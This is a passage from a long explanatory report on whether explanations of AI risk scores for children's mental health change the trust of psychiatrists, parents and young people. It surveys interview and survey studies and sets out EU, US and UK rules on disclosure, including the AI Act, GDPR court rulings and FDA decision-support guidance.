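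The researchers could then randomly assign psychiatrists to see the score alone, the score with its real explanation, or the score with a scrambled one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to scramble explanations. In ten cases, its researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs without telling the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. If child psychiatrists followed scores just as readily with scrambled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations would make little difference to their decisions.

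## What parents and young people want to know and what changes their trust

A psychiatrist who doubts a risk score can examine the child again, but parents can't. They usually hear about the score only after a clinician has decided it is worth mentioning. Parents, teenagers and adult patients often tell researchers that an explanation would help them trust medical software. Very few researchers have measured whether anything changes that trust, and the main trial that did so didn't give anyone an explanation of their score.

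### Five conditions for trust

For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools in Health Care*, Rai and colleagues interviewed 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 software developers in 2023. The interviews were about tools that use data from phones and wearable devices, such as movement, location and voice, to infer how a person feels or behaves. For example, such a tool might indicate to a psychiatrist that a boy has been anxious this week. These tools mostly describe the present, so the answers apply only partly to a score that forecasts an illness years ahead. The table of participants also lists nine of the 20 adolescents with no diagnosis, although the abstract describes all of them as having one, such as autism, anxiety or ADHD.

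The researchers sorted the answers into five conditions for trust: agreement with what people already believe or hear from trusted sources, rigorous training and testing, explainability, the ability to handle complex and varied illness, and a role that supports clinicians without replacing them. The table shows how many people in each group raised each point.

| Condition | Adolescents | Caregivers | Clinicians | Developers | All 80 |
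|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: with the person's own beliefs and experience | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Agreement: with other trusted sources | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 22 |
| Rigour: open, representative and extensive training | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Rigour: evidence of accuracy and validation | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Explainability: which inputs contributed | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Explainability: clear criteria for classification | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
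| Complexity: the complexities of illness | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Complexity: differences between patients' symptoms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Supporting role for the software | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

One person could appear in several rows, so the number of people who mentioned each theme can only be given as a range. Between 22 and 39 people mentioned some kind of agreement, between 19 and 32 mentioned rigour, and between 11 and 18 mentioned some kind of explanation. More people therefore mentioned agreement than explanation, but it is unclear whether more mentioned agreement than rigour.

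A feature attribution would satisfy only the seven people who wanted to know which inputs had contributed. It would not help the clinician who wanted to know why a cutoff was 15 rather than 20.

Adolescents, caregivers and clinicians checked the software's results against different things. Adolescents often compared them with their own feelings, and one wasn't sure about trusting a tool that rated them as very sad on a day when they didn't feel sad. Caregivers turned to doctors, and one would believe a surprising result only if a second or third opinion agreed. Clinicians wanted results to fit established diagnostic criteria, and some would be more receptive if respected colleagues used the tool. One clinician had noticed that patients asked questions about products from Google, Amazon or Meta but not about one from the VA, the American health service for veterans.

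### When agreement is a good reason for trust

A mother whose opinion matches a risk score can have good reason to feel surer of both. Suppose mothers correctly judge whether their child needs help in 70 of 100 cases, and the score does so in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the mother and the score are both right about 56 children and both wrong about 6. They agree about these 62 children and are right about 90% of them.

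Many scores for children depend partly on a parent's questionnaire. A score that only reflects the parent's own opinion adds no evidence, even if the parent finds it reassuring. An explanation showing that the parent's answers produced most of the score could help them see that it isn't a second opinion.

In the example, the score is right and the mothers are wrong about 24 children. Mothers who trusted the score only when it agreed with them would also gain nothing from it in those cases. Rai and colleagues call this a paradox. Developers build these tools to pick up signs that people miss, but people judge the tools by whether the results already make sense to them.

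A risk score may lead young people to see in themselves what it predicts, and so to believe it. One adolescent said that if they began to feel the way the software described, they would "latch onto the idea more", and added, "It wasn't there before, but now I'm thinking about it." A girl who hears that she has a high risk of depression could mistake an ordinary bad week for the first sign of it and then trust the score more.

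Most parents can't evaluate a model themselves, so it makes sense for them to rely on sources they trust, as long as someone in the chain has evaluated it. A father may trust his daughter's psychiatrist, who trusts the hospital's choice of software, and the hospital may have relied on the supplier's brochure. Each has an understandable reason, yet nobody may have tested the model on children like his daughter. Rai and colleagues suggest that hospitals set up review boards to vet such tools before anyone uses them, and that the software prompt clinicians to consider when its output might be wrong, but they tested neither idea.

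### What interview counts can't show

The counts show how many people raised a point in an interview of about 45 minutes, not how many hold the view or how much it matters to them. According to the table, no adolescent said that software should only support a clinician's judgement. Yet the paper quotes two adolescents to illustrate that condition, one of whom wanted the software to be "just one component of the overall assessment". A zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the group held the view.

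The paper's discussion also overstates its counts by reporting that many caregivers would trust results that confirmed their understanding of their child, when the table lists only one. A caregiver quoted under the same heading had received a research report that described their son very differently from what they expected, and asked how the researchers had collected and interpreted the data. This suggests that families may want an explanation most when a score surprises them, which a simple ranking of conditions for trust would not show.

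People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. An adolescent who asks for proof of accuracy might in practice believe whatever a kind doctor tells her. To find out, researchers have to vary what people are shown and measure their trust afterwards.

### A randomised survey of psychiatric patients

In 2023, a Danish group tested whether information about machine learning changes adult patients' trust in its use in psychiatry, using the same design as the trial among psychiatric staff in the Central Denmark Region. The researchers invited 6,000 randomly chosen patients of the region's psychiatric services to an online survey, and 992 completed it. Of these, 330 saw four slides about how a machine learning system works and how it may help clinicians, 343 saw four slides about ordinary clinical decisions, and 319 saw no slides. Everyone then rated statements from 0 (totally disagree)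 to 10 (totally agree). Three statements measured trust, for instance whether the patient felt safe with professionals making decisions with the support of such models, and five measured distrust.

| Slides on machine learning, compared with | Change in trust (95% interval) | Change in distrust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Slides on ordinary decisions | +5% (1% to 9%) | −3% (−5% to −1%) |
| No slides | +4% (1% to 8%) | −4% (−8% to −1%) |

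The two comparison groups hardly differed from each other, so the effect probably came from the content of the machine learning slides, not just from having something to read. The effect was small, as the researchers had expected from four slides, and they measured it straight away, so it may not have lasted. It seemed stronger in women than in men, and stronger in patients with mood or anxiety disorders than in the rest, who included those with psychotic disorders.

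Patients also rated how important it was to them to be able to get an explanation of why a model recommends a treatment. The median rating was 10 out of 10, so at least half gave the highest rating. Patients who had seen the machine learning slides rated it higher than those who had seen no slides. The slides may have made patients a little more trusting and keener to get an explanation.

The trial showed that a general pamphlet raised trust slightly and, separately, that patients wanted explanations. The researchers conclude that developers should emphasise explainability to ensure trust. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial couldn't show whether explanations would raise trust further, because no patient saw a score, an explanation or a treatment recommendation.

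Patients could also say they wanted an explanation without having to give anything up for it. A patient who rates its importance 10 out of 10 might still choose a more accurate model without one, or might never read it. Only about one in six invited patients completed the survey, and all of them were at least 18, so the results can't show how a 14-year-old or her parents would respond.

American adults express a similar wish. In a survey of 500, about 80% valued being able to understand the individual factors behind their risk (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2024, *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*). But at most about a third were comfortable with software replacing a professional in various prediction and diagnosis tasks. Many people who want to know the reasons for their risk would evidently still prefer a person to assess it. If AI led to a wrong diagnosis, 82% would hold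 the health professional responsible, which suggests that they expect professionals to check the software's work.

### What young people say

Researchers have mostly asked teenagers about hypothetical software. For *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) showed 16 Americans aged 13 to 17 four invented products and asked for their opinions. Fourteen were girls. The researchers recruited mainly through two summer programmes on health care careers, so the group was probably more interested in medicine than most teenagers.

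One product, HealthRisk AI, gave doctors a risk score for illnesses such as flu and diabetes, based on 30,000 patient charts. The number of charts impressed several participants, and one would trust the score because it drew on information from so many other people. That participant's trust was based on a general fact about the model, without any explanation of an individual score.

A large dataset is a weak reason to trust a score. If 1% of the 30,000 patients had the outcome, the charts would contain only 300 cases. If one patient in 50 was in foster care, and their risk was average, about six of those cases would be patients in foster care. Shortreed and colleagues' simpler suicide model used far more data and still overstated the risk of the patients it ranked highest.

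Some of the teenagers reasoned quite carefully about the score. One would trust it for a cold or flu but not for a rare condition, because the charts would include fewer examples of it. Others had less faith in scores for mental health, since people differ in how they experience it and how much stress they can bear. One thought a proper analysis would need to include a patient's neighbourhood, family life and income.

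Several participants wanted to deal with the software through a doctor. One trusted their doctor more because the doctor "knows me at a human level". Another thought doctors should make their own prediction first, then use the software to check whether they had overlooked something. Researchers have proposed much the same remedy for over-reliance. Some participants also feared that using software in an appointment could let their parents find out things they had told the doctor.

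Past experience also affected trust. Participants who had looked up a headache online and found frightening diseases were warier of a hypothetical medical chatbot, as were some who had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. Such experiences are a reasonable starting point for judging another chatbot, but they have little bearing on a risk score that researchers have tested on thousands of children. Families may not see the difference unless someone explains it.

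The teenagers talked a lot about what they could do with a score. One imagined the doctor presenting the risk together with a way to prevent the illness. Lee and colleagues recommend software that helps adolescents learn from the result, for example with simple explanations written by a language model. They did not test this, and such explanations would still have to include a warning that the inputs behind a score aren't necessarily causes of the illness.

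A team at King's College London used fiction in a similar way to discuss a tool it is developing. *Technology matters* (2025) describes the tool as software that analyses parents' speech and could one day contribute to a child's mental health assessment. The team worked with a science fiction writer on two stories about the tool's possible futures, then discussed the stories in workshops with young people and parents.

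Explaining a result from such a tool could be awkward, because the assessment concerns the child but the explanation would describe how the parent talks. A mother might learn that her tone of voice had raised her son's score, and he might learn it too. Stories let families think about these situations before the tool reaches a clinic. They can't show how much a family would trust a result about their own child, because the reader of a story has much less at stake.

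### What parents say about prediction

Parents were lukewarm about risk prediction in 2020. That spring, Sisk, Antes and colleagues (2020) surveyed 804 American parents for *Parental Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence-Driven Precision Medicine Technologies in Pediatric Healthcare*. The parents rated how open they were to computer programs doing various tasks in their child's care, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Openness averaged 3.8 for diagnosis, 3.6 for medical guidance, 3.2 for choosing a treatment and 3.1 for predicting risks, including the risk that the child would develop depression.

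Parents rated quality and accuracy as their most important concern (4.3), followed by privacy (4.2) and shared decisions (4.1). The researchers had expected transparency to be one of nine separate concerns, but it didn't emerge as one in their factor analysis. This method groups questions that people tend to answer alike, so parents may have cared about transparency without treating it as a distinct subject.

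Parents in the survey rated privacy as very important, but those who cared more about it were hardly less open to the technology (a correlation of −0.03). General faith in technology was much more strongly related to openness (0.36). A concern that parents rate highly can therefore be a poor predictor of who is willing to use the software, although a survey taken at one time can't show what would change a parent's mind.

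A more recent Dutch study suggests why prediction makes parents uneasy. For *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 18 parents, 16 of them mothers, whose babies had been in neonatal intensive care. The parents discussed a model that gives early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another that uses recordings of brain activity to predict a very premature baby's later development.

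Parents generally welcomed a sepsis warning because doctors could act on it at once. They had more doubts about a long-term forecast. One said that hearing of a 70% chance of ADHD might change how they saw their child. Another spoke of "a living loss", a grief for something that might never happen. Some would rather not receive such a forecast, while others saw value in it if it led to timely treatment or came with long-term support.

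A better explanation would not remove most of these worries. A mother could fully understand why the model gave her baby a 70% chance of ADHD, believe the figure and still wish she had never heard it. Some parents wanted professionals to explain what the number would mean for their child and for them as parents, which they could not learn from a list of the brain signals behind the score.

Most of the Dutch parents nevertheless wanted to know whether doctors were using AI and what it had predicted. Some wanted to be told at admission, others once the AI had influenced a decision. Schuitmaker and colleagues also report a tension between wanting information and being stressed by too much of it, so a clinic might do best to mention the AI early and offer the details later.

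The parents, especially first-time parents, also worried that a prediction would make them doubt their own instincts. One had recognised their child's pneumonia by instinct when no monitor had sounded an alarm. Others hoped that software would confirm their concerns when doctors dismissed them as overanxious. Such a parent may welcome a high score because it supports her concerns, which makes it harder for her to judge whether the score is any good.

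### Willingness to use a score without much trust

Egyptian parents face a different choice because many struggle to find a specialist. *Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt* (Yogarajah, Metwally and colleagues, 2026) draws on focus groups with 21 parents of young autistic children and 28 health professionals. One parent had waited more than six months for an assessment and then got different answers from different doctors. Another lived two hours from the nearest centre.

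| Raised in the discussion | Parents (of 21) | Professionals (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI-based screening | 9 | 19 |
| Preference for explainable results | 15 | 17 |
| Need for tools adapted to the local culture | 12 | 16 |
| Risks to privacy and data security | 17 | 23 |

More parents mentioned explanations than voiced support for the screening itself. But the researchers had given participants a note on how AI can show the reasoning behind its decisions, "so you know it's not just a random guess". Reading this would make people more likely to mention explanations, and to do so favourably. Yogarajah and colleagues caution that the counts show how prominent a subject was, not how many people agreed. They describe parents as more open to AI than professionals, but a smaller share of parents than of professionals voiced support for it, and the counts can't show which group was more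 open.

The shortage of specialists may explain some of the parents' openness. One said it wouldn't matter whether a machine raised the alarm as long as help came faster. This parent might rely on the software to avoid a long wait, even with only modest trust in it. High use of a screening tool where specialists are scarce would therefore be poor evidence that parents trust it. Another parent, from Cairo, wanted to talk to a person, "not an app that gives me a score". *Between Hope and Skepticism* (Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues, 2026) reports that in rural Iran, where specialists are also scarce, parents of children with chronic physical illnesses were sceptical of software that makes decisions by itself.

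### Wanting, understanding and trusting

A parent can want an explanation, understand it, trust the score or trust the clinician without doing the others. The father of the 14-year-old girl whose score was 20% asks for the explanation and sees the four bars. He concludes that getting her back to school would lower her risk, although the bars don't show that. He now trusts the score more because it seems to offer a solution, and trusts the psychiatrist less because she hasn't recommended a return to school. Researchers who asked him only whether he had wanted or liked the explanation would count it as a success and miss his misunderstanding.

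A mother who talks to the psychiatrist and gets a kitchen accident removed from her daughter's record of self-harm may trust the software less but the psychiatrist more, and both changes seem justified. If researchers measured success by higher trust in the score, they would count this useful conversation as a failure.

Researchers could measure the four separately by asking parents different questions about the same score.

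| | A question for the parent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting an explanation | Would you like to see why the score is 20%? | Strong in adult patients, and common among parents in discussions |
| Understanding it | Does the display show that her risk would fall if she went back to school? | These surveys and discussions did not test it |
| Trusting the score | How far would you rely on this score in deciding about her care? | A general pamphlet slightly raised adults' trust in such software |
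| Trusting the clinician | Would you follow the psychiatrist's advice if it differed from the score? | Many want a clinician to check the software, but nobody measured the effect of an explanation on trust in her |

No experiment seems to have compared parents' trust in a child's risk score with and without an explanation. In the American project in which clinicians used a treatment-selection prototype with six adolescents and their parents, every family's appointment included the software, so there was no comparison without it. The Danish researchers cite a slightly closer experiment by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, which mostly involved members of the general public. Briefly explaining how an algorithm assesses skin cancer risk from features such as shape, size and colour made people less reluctant to use it. However, the explanation covered only the algorithm's general method, and assessing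 skin cancer risk is very different from forecasting a child's mental health.

A first experiment could randomly assign parents to see risk scores for an invented child, either alone or with an explanation. Researchers would make some of the scores deliberately wrong to test whether the explanation raised trust only in the correct ones. This would be safe and fairly cheap, but parents would have neither years of experience with the child nor a family doctor who knows her, which many people in the American interviews relied on.

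The researchers could replace some of this by describing the child's behaviour at home before showing the score. The score would agree with the description for half of the parents and contradict it for the rest. This would show whether an explanation makes parents more willing to consider a correct score that surprises them, or only more confident in one they already believed. A later study with real families would be harder to run fairly, because a clinic that withheld an available explanation from half of them would have to justify that to parents who asked for one.

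## What the law requires and the reasons it gives

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom already have rules that affect what a hospital or supplier must disclose about a risk score, but the rules differ on who gets the information and why.

Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide in the coming year and shows the result to its psychiatrists. A 14-year-old girl who has had suicidal thoughts comes in with her mother, and the software estimates her risk at 20%. What the psychiatrist, the girl and her mother can find out about that estimate depends a good deal on where the hospital is.

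### Instructions and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the girl's score would probably come from one. European law treats software for predicting disease as a medical device, and an outside body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

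Article 13 requires the supplier to give the hospital instructions for use that cover the software's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could lead to harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. For the girl's psychiatrist, the most useful information might be that the supplier had tested the model only on adults. The instructions must also describe any software features that help to explain a score, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore seems to allow a score without a feature attribution, as long as the psychiatrist can interpret the score and use it properly.

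Article 14 requires the supplier to design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, so the psychiatrist must be free to admit the girl even if her score is low. The Act's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't specify how a busy psychiatrist is to notice her own over-reliance, and the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to think that an explanation will make her notice it.

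The hospital must also keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A girl may first hear about the score when she is 18, and the logs may have been deleted by then.

### Who has a right to an explanation under the AI Act

All of this information goes to the hospital. Article 26 includes a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation. These provisions could help the girl herself, but they apply only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and marking exams. Medical devices come under a different list, Annex I.

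*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a listed system's output. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This is closer to the psychiatrist's own reasons than to a bar chart. The right applies even if the software did not decide alone.

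Annex III does not list psychiatric assessment, but it does list emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for essential services, including health care. The same score could therefore carry different rights depending on its intended use.

| Intended use of the score | Likely category | Notice and right to an explanation under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A psychiatrist considers it during an assessment | Medical device only | No |
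| An emergency department uses it to decide whom to see first | Medical device and Annex III | Yes |
| A public authority uses it to decide who qualifies for a service | Annex III, and probably a medical device | Yes |

The second and third rows reflect one interpretation of the legal text, and courts may interpret it differently. But a recital to the 2026 amendments confirms that one system can belong to both categories.

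The AI Act gives the girl a right to an explanation if the emergency department makes her wait an extra hour because her score is low, but not if a psychiatrist sends her home because of the same score, which may be the most dangerous decision of all. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) defends Article 86 on the ground that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why it was made. That reason applies at least as strongly to the decision to send her home. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, wants people always to have a right to an explanation, which goes further than the Act does.

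### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

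In October 2026, the AI Act's rules on instructions, oversight and notice do not yet apply to the girl's hospital, but device law already requires the supplier to provide instructions and clinical evidence. The hospital must take measures to help its staff understand AI, though the Omnibus makes clear that it needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The timing of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A patient who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether it had any effect yet.

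The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, the supplier may keep selling new copies of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged suicide risk tool in 2030, and none of these duties would apply. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives suppliers a reason not to change an old model, even when it needs updating.

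In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical device law, along with other product laws, to a list of products that most of the Act does not cover directly, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The final text moved only machinery. Medical technologies remain subject to both device law and the Act, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. The Omnibus justifies the overlap by citing risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency.

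The Commission can still reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that suppliers can skip the duplicated duties. It may limit the articles on instructions and oversight, among others. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains. A hospital that buys software now can't be sure which rules will govern that software in 2028.

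An amendment to the Act lets hospitals that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only suppliers had this permission. A hospital could now compare scores with outcomes for each ethnic group, which could help it find faults that an explanation hides. The amendment does not require hospitals to make this comparison.

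### Automated decisions about a child under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers the girl's score. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. It normally doesn't apply if the psychiatrist interviews the girl, weighs the score and makes the decision herself. Article 22 would apply if the software alone sent home every adolescent with a score below 10%.

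Having a person sign off on a decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. Suppose the hospital's psychiatrists record their own view before seeing each score. They would have admitted 30 of 200 adolescents with low scores, but after seeing the scores they admit only two. The hospital would then find it hard to argue that the scores merely inform its decisions.

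Courts do not have to treat hospitals like lenders, and the judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. But if its reasoning applies to hospitals, clinicians' over-reliance would strengthen a patient's legal claim to an explanation.

The rules are stricter for health data. A hospital may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the patient's rights in either case. Under Recital 71, such a decision "should not concern a child". Children receive special protection, according to another recital, because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves, and Article 22 contains no ban for children. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities concluded that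 Recital 71 is not an absolute prohibition. They gave protecting a child's welfare as an example of when an automated decision might be necessary. A hospital could cite that example to justify an urgent suicide alert, but it would be a poor argument for automatically sending a child home.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was good, so it did little to explain the refusal.

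An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which values stayed the same. The Court of Justice held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to be an adequate explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her express her view and contest the decision.

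The Court suggested that it might be enough to give the woman a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For the girl, the hospital might say that her score would have been 9% without the earlier overdose in her record. She could challenge the score if that overdose never happened.

The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. A fluent paragraph that a language model wrote afterwards would probably not meet the requirement if it did not reflect how the risk model had worked. The hospital is accountable for its own use of the girl's data, so it can't leave this to the supplier. It would be wise to get the information it needs before signing the contract.

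A supplier's trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing the request. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it gives the girl no clear right to have the model explained if the psychiatrist really did make the decision herself. The girl can still ask for the personal data the hospital holds about her, which should include the score and the entries behind it, and have mistakes corrected. An explanation makes it easier to see which mistakes matter, but she can find an accident recorded as self-harm without one.

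The GDPR requires clear and plain language, particularly in information addressed to a child. The right of access belongs to the girl, though national law determines when a parent may use it for her. The regulation also protects the rights of other people named in the record and lets countries restrict access to protect the girl. These provisions can allow some of what she has said in confidence to be withheld from her father, but they don't settle every family dispute.

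### The American test of independent review

In the United States, what the software shows the psychiatrist can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. A 2016 law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the final guidance the FDA issued in January 2026, explains how the agency applies that law.

To qualify for the exclusion, the software must meet four conditions:

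1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

The legal reason for transparency is in the fourth condition, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* quotes. Congress left the software outside device regulation if the psychiatrist can check the recommendation for herself, and the FDA regulates it as a device if she can't. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the two categories "non-device" and "device" decision support.

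It isn't clear which category the girl's score belongs to. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease or condition failed the third condition. The new guidance is more permissive in some respects. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate output. A bare probability of suicide may not count as such an output, so much would depend on what the supplier claimed for it.

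According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for its output. A psychiatrist with an hour for the girl's assessment might have time for that review, but a doctor in a crowded emergency department might not, even with the same display.

The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition mostly concern the model in general. Frier Levitt, another law firm, lists the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The psychiatrist might learn from this information that the model had never been validated on anyone under 18, which would be a better reason to distrust the girl's score than anything in a feature attribution.

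The condition concerns what the supplier intends the software to make possible, so a supplier can meet it even if few psychiatrists ever open the explanation. Software excluded from the device definition does not need FDA review before it goes on sale. A model that shows its reasons may therefore reach the girl's psychiatrist with less outside checking of its accuracy than a model that shows none.

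The exclusion does not extend to software intended for families, because it covers only support for health professionals. Under the guidance, the FDA's existing digital health policies continue to apply to device software for patients or caregivers, and the CITI Program, which trains researchers, describes such software as "generally device territory". If the hospital's app calculated and displayed the girl's risk for her mother, the supplier would probably have to treat that function as a device. The psychiatrist could tell the mother the same number in conversation without changing the software's status, though the FDA guidance does not require her to.

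### What American record systems must disclose

A separate federal rule covers software built into certified electronic health records. It took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. If a hospital's record system vendor also supplies its suicide risk model, the vendor must give users detailed "source attributes", including the model's purpose, its inputs, the data used to develop it, uses to avoid, and how the developers tested its validity and fairness.

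People often call this collection of facts a model card. The federal health IT office, now called ASTP/ONC, introduced it to help users judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Like the FDA's guidance, the rule does not give the girl or her mother a right to any of the information, though state law may require a hospital to tell them more. The rule also does not require a reason for each score.

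In December 2025 the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. As a whole, the proposal would eliminate 34 of 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* states that the change to decision support would take effect as soon as a final rule did. The rule was still a proposal on 27 February 2026, when the California Attorney General (2026) sent a letter about it. Unless a final rule has since taken effect, developers must still provide the information.

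The office gave two reasons for removal, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It said that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful and that the White House favoured deregulation of AI. The first is a fair point about doctors, who rarely have time to read a model's documentation between patients. It is a weaker objection to the cards themselves, because a hospital's purchasing committee might read one, discover that the test data included no adolescents and decline to buy the model. A study of how often clinicians opened the cards would miss that benefit.

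### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medical device regulations cover software with a medical purpose, so the supplier of the suicide risk model would have to meet them before selling it. Data protection law governs the hospital's use of the girl's records. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 with more permissive rules on automated decisions, but keeps tight limits on decisions based on health data.

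The British rules apply when a significant decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". The hospital must then tell the girl about the decision and let her respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. As in the EU, the rules do not apply if a psychiatrist really considers the case. A 14-year-old who understands her data rights can generally exercise them herself.

In England, clinical guidance is a greater obstacle to the hospital's plan than any of these laws. NICE advises against using risk assessment tools to predict suicide, so a hospital that adopted the score would have to justify departing from that advice, even if it explained the score well.

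### Which reasons depend on better decisions

These laws give four main reasons for disclosure. Lawmakers often combine them in one rule, but they rest on different assumptions.

| Reason | Where it appears | Does it depend on explanations improving clinicians' decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Device law, FDA review of devices, the AI Act's accuracy requirements | No, if testing and monitoring find the faults |
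| Oversight | The AI Act's Article 14, the FDA's test of independent review | Largely |
| Individual rights | The GDPR, Article 86, the AI Act's duty of notice, British data law | No, but the person must be able to understand the explanation and use it |
| Market information | Instructions for use, American model cards | No, but buyers must read the information and be able to compare products |

The safety reason mostly supports disclosing test results. If a model's scores are twice the true risk for adolescents in foster care, a regulator can find this by comparing scores with outcomes, but a psychiatrist reading the explanation of one patient's score probably can't. The market information reason also mostly supports disclosing test results. A hospital choosing between two suicide risk tools needs comparable figures on their accuracy in adolescents, and explanations of individual scores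 don't provide them.

The argument from individual rights would hold even if every experiment showed that explanations made no difference to clinicians. The Court of Justice based its ruling on a person's ability to contest a decision, and the woman who was refused a phone contract did not have to show that explanations make credit scores more accurate. However, this argument assumes that people can understand the explanations they receive. If a 14-year-old and her mother can't understand a counterfactual, or mistake it for medical advice, it doesn't help them contest a decision. A hospital that wanted to comply in earnest could test its wording on teenagers and parents first.

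The experiments on wrong advice could weaken the oversight reason more than the others. Article 14 could still work if the results were disappointing, because it also relies on training, authority to override the software and knowledge of its limits. A hospital could meet much of it with good test data and enough time for assessments. The American exclusion is more vulnerable because the clinician's review replaces the FDA's. Part of it could still be justified, because a psychiatrist who learns that a model has never been tested on adolescents has a reason to disregard its score. But if seeing the basis of a recommendation does not help clinicians reject a wrong one, it is hard to see why it should exempt the software from an outside check of its accuracy.

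The reasons can also conflict. Suppose experiments showed that bars beside a score made psychiatrists more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Automation bias would then be a reason to remove the bars from the psychiatrist's screen, but the girl might still have a right to an explanation. A hospital could address both by keeping the explanation on file and giving it to the family on request, with a clinician to take them through it. None of the European rights described here requires the hospital to show the psychiatrist an explanation every time she opens the girl's record.
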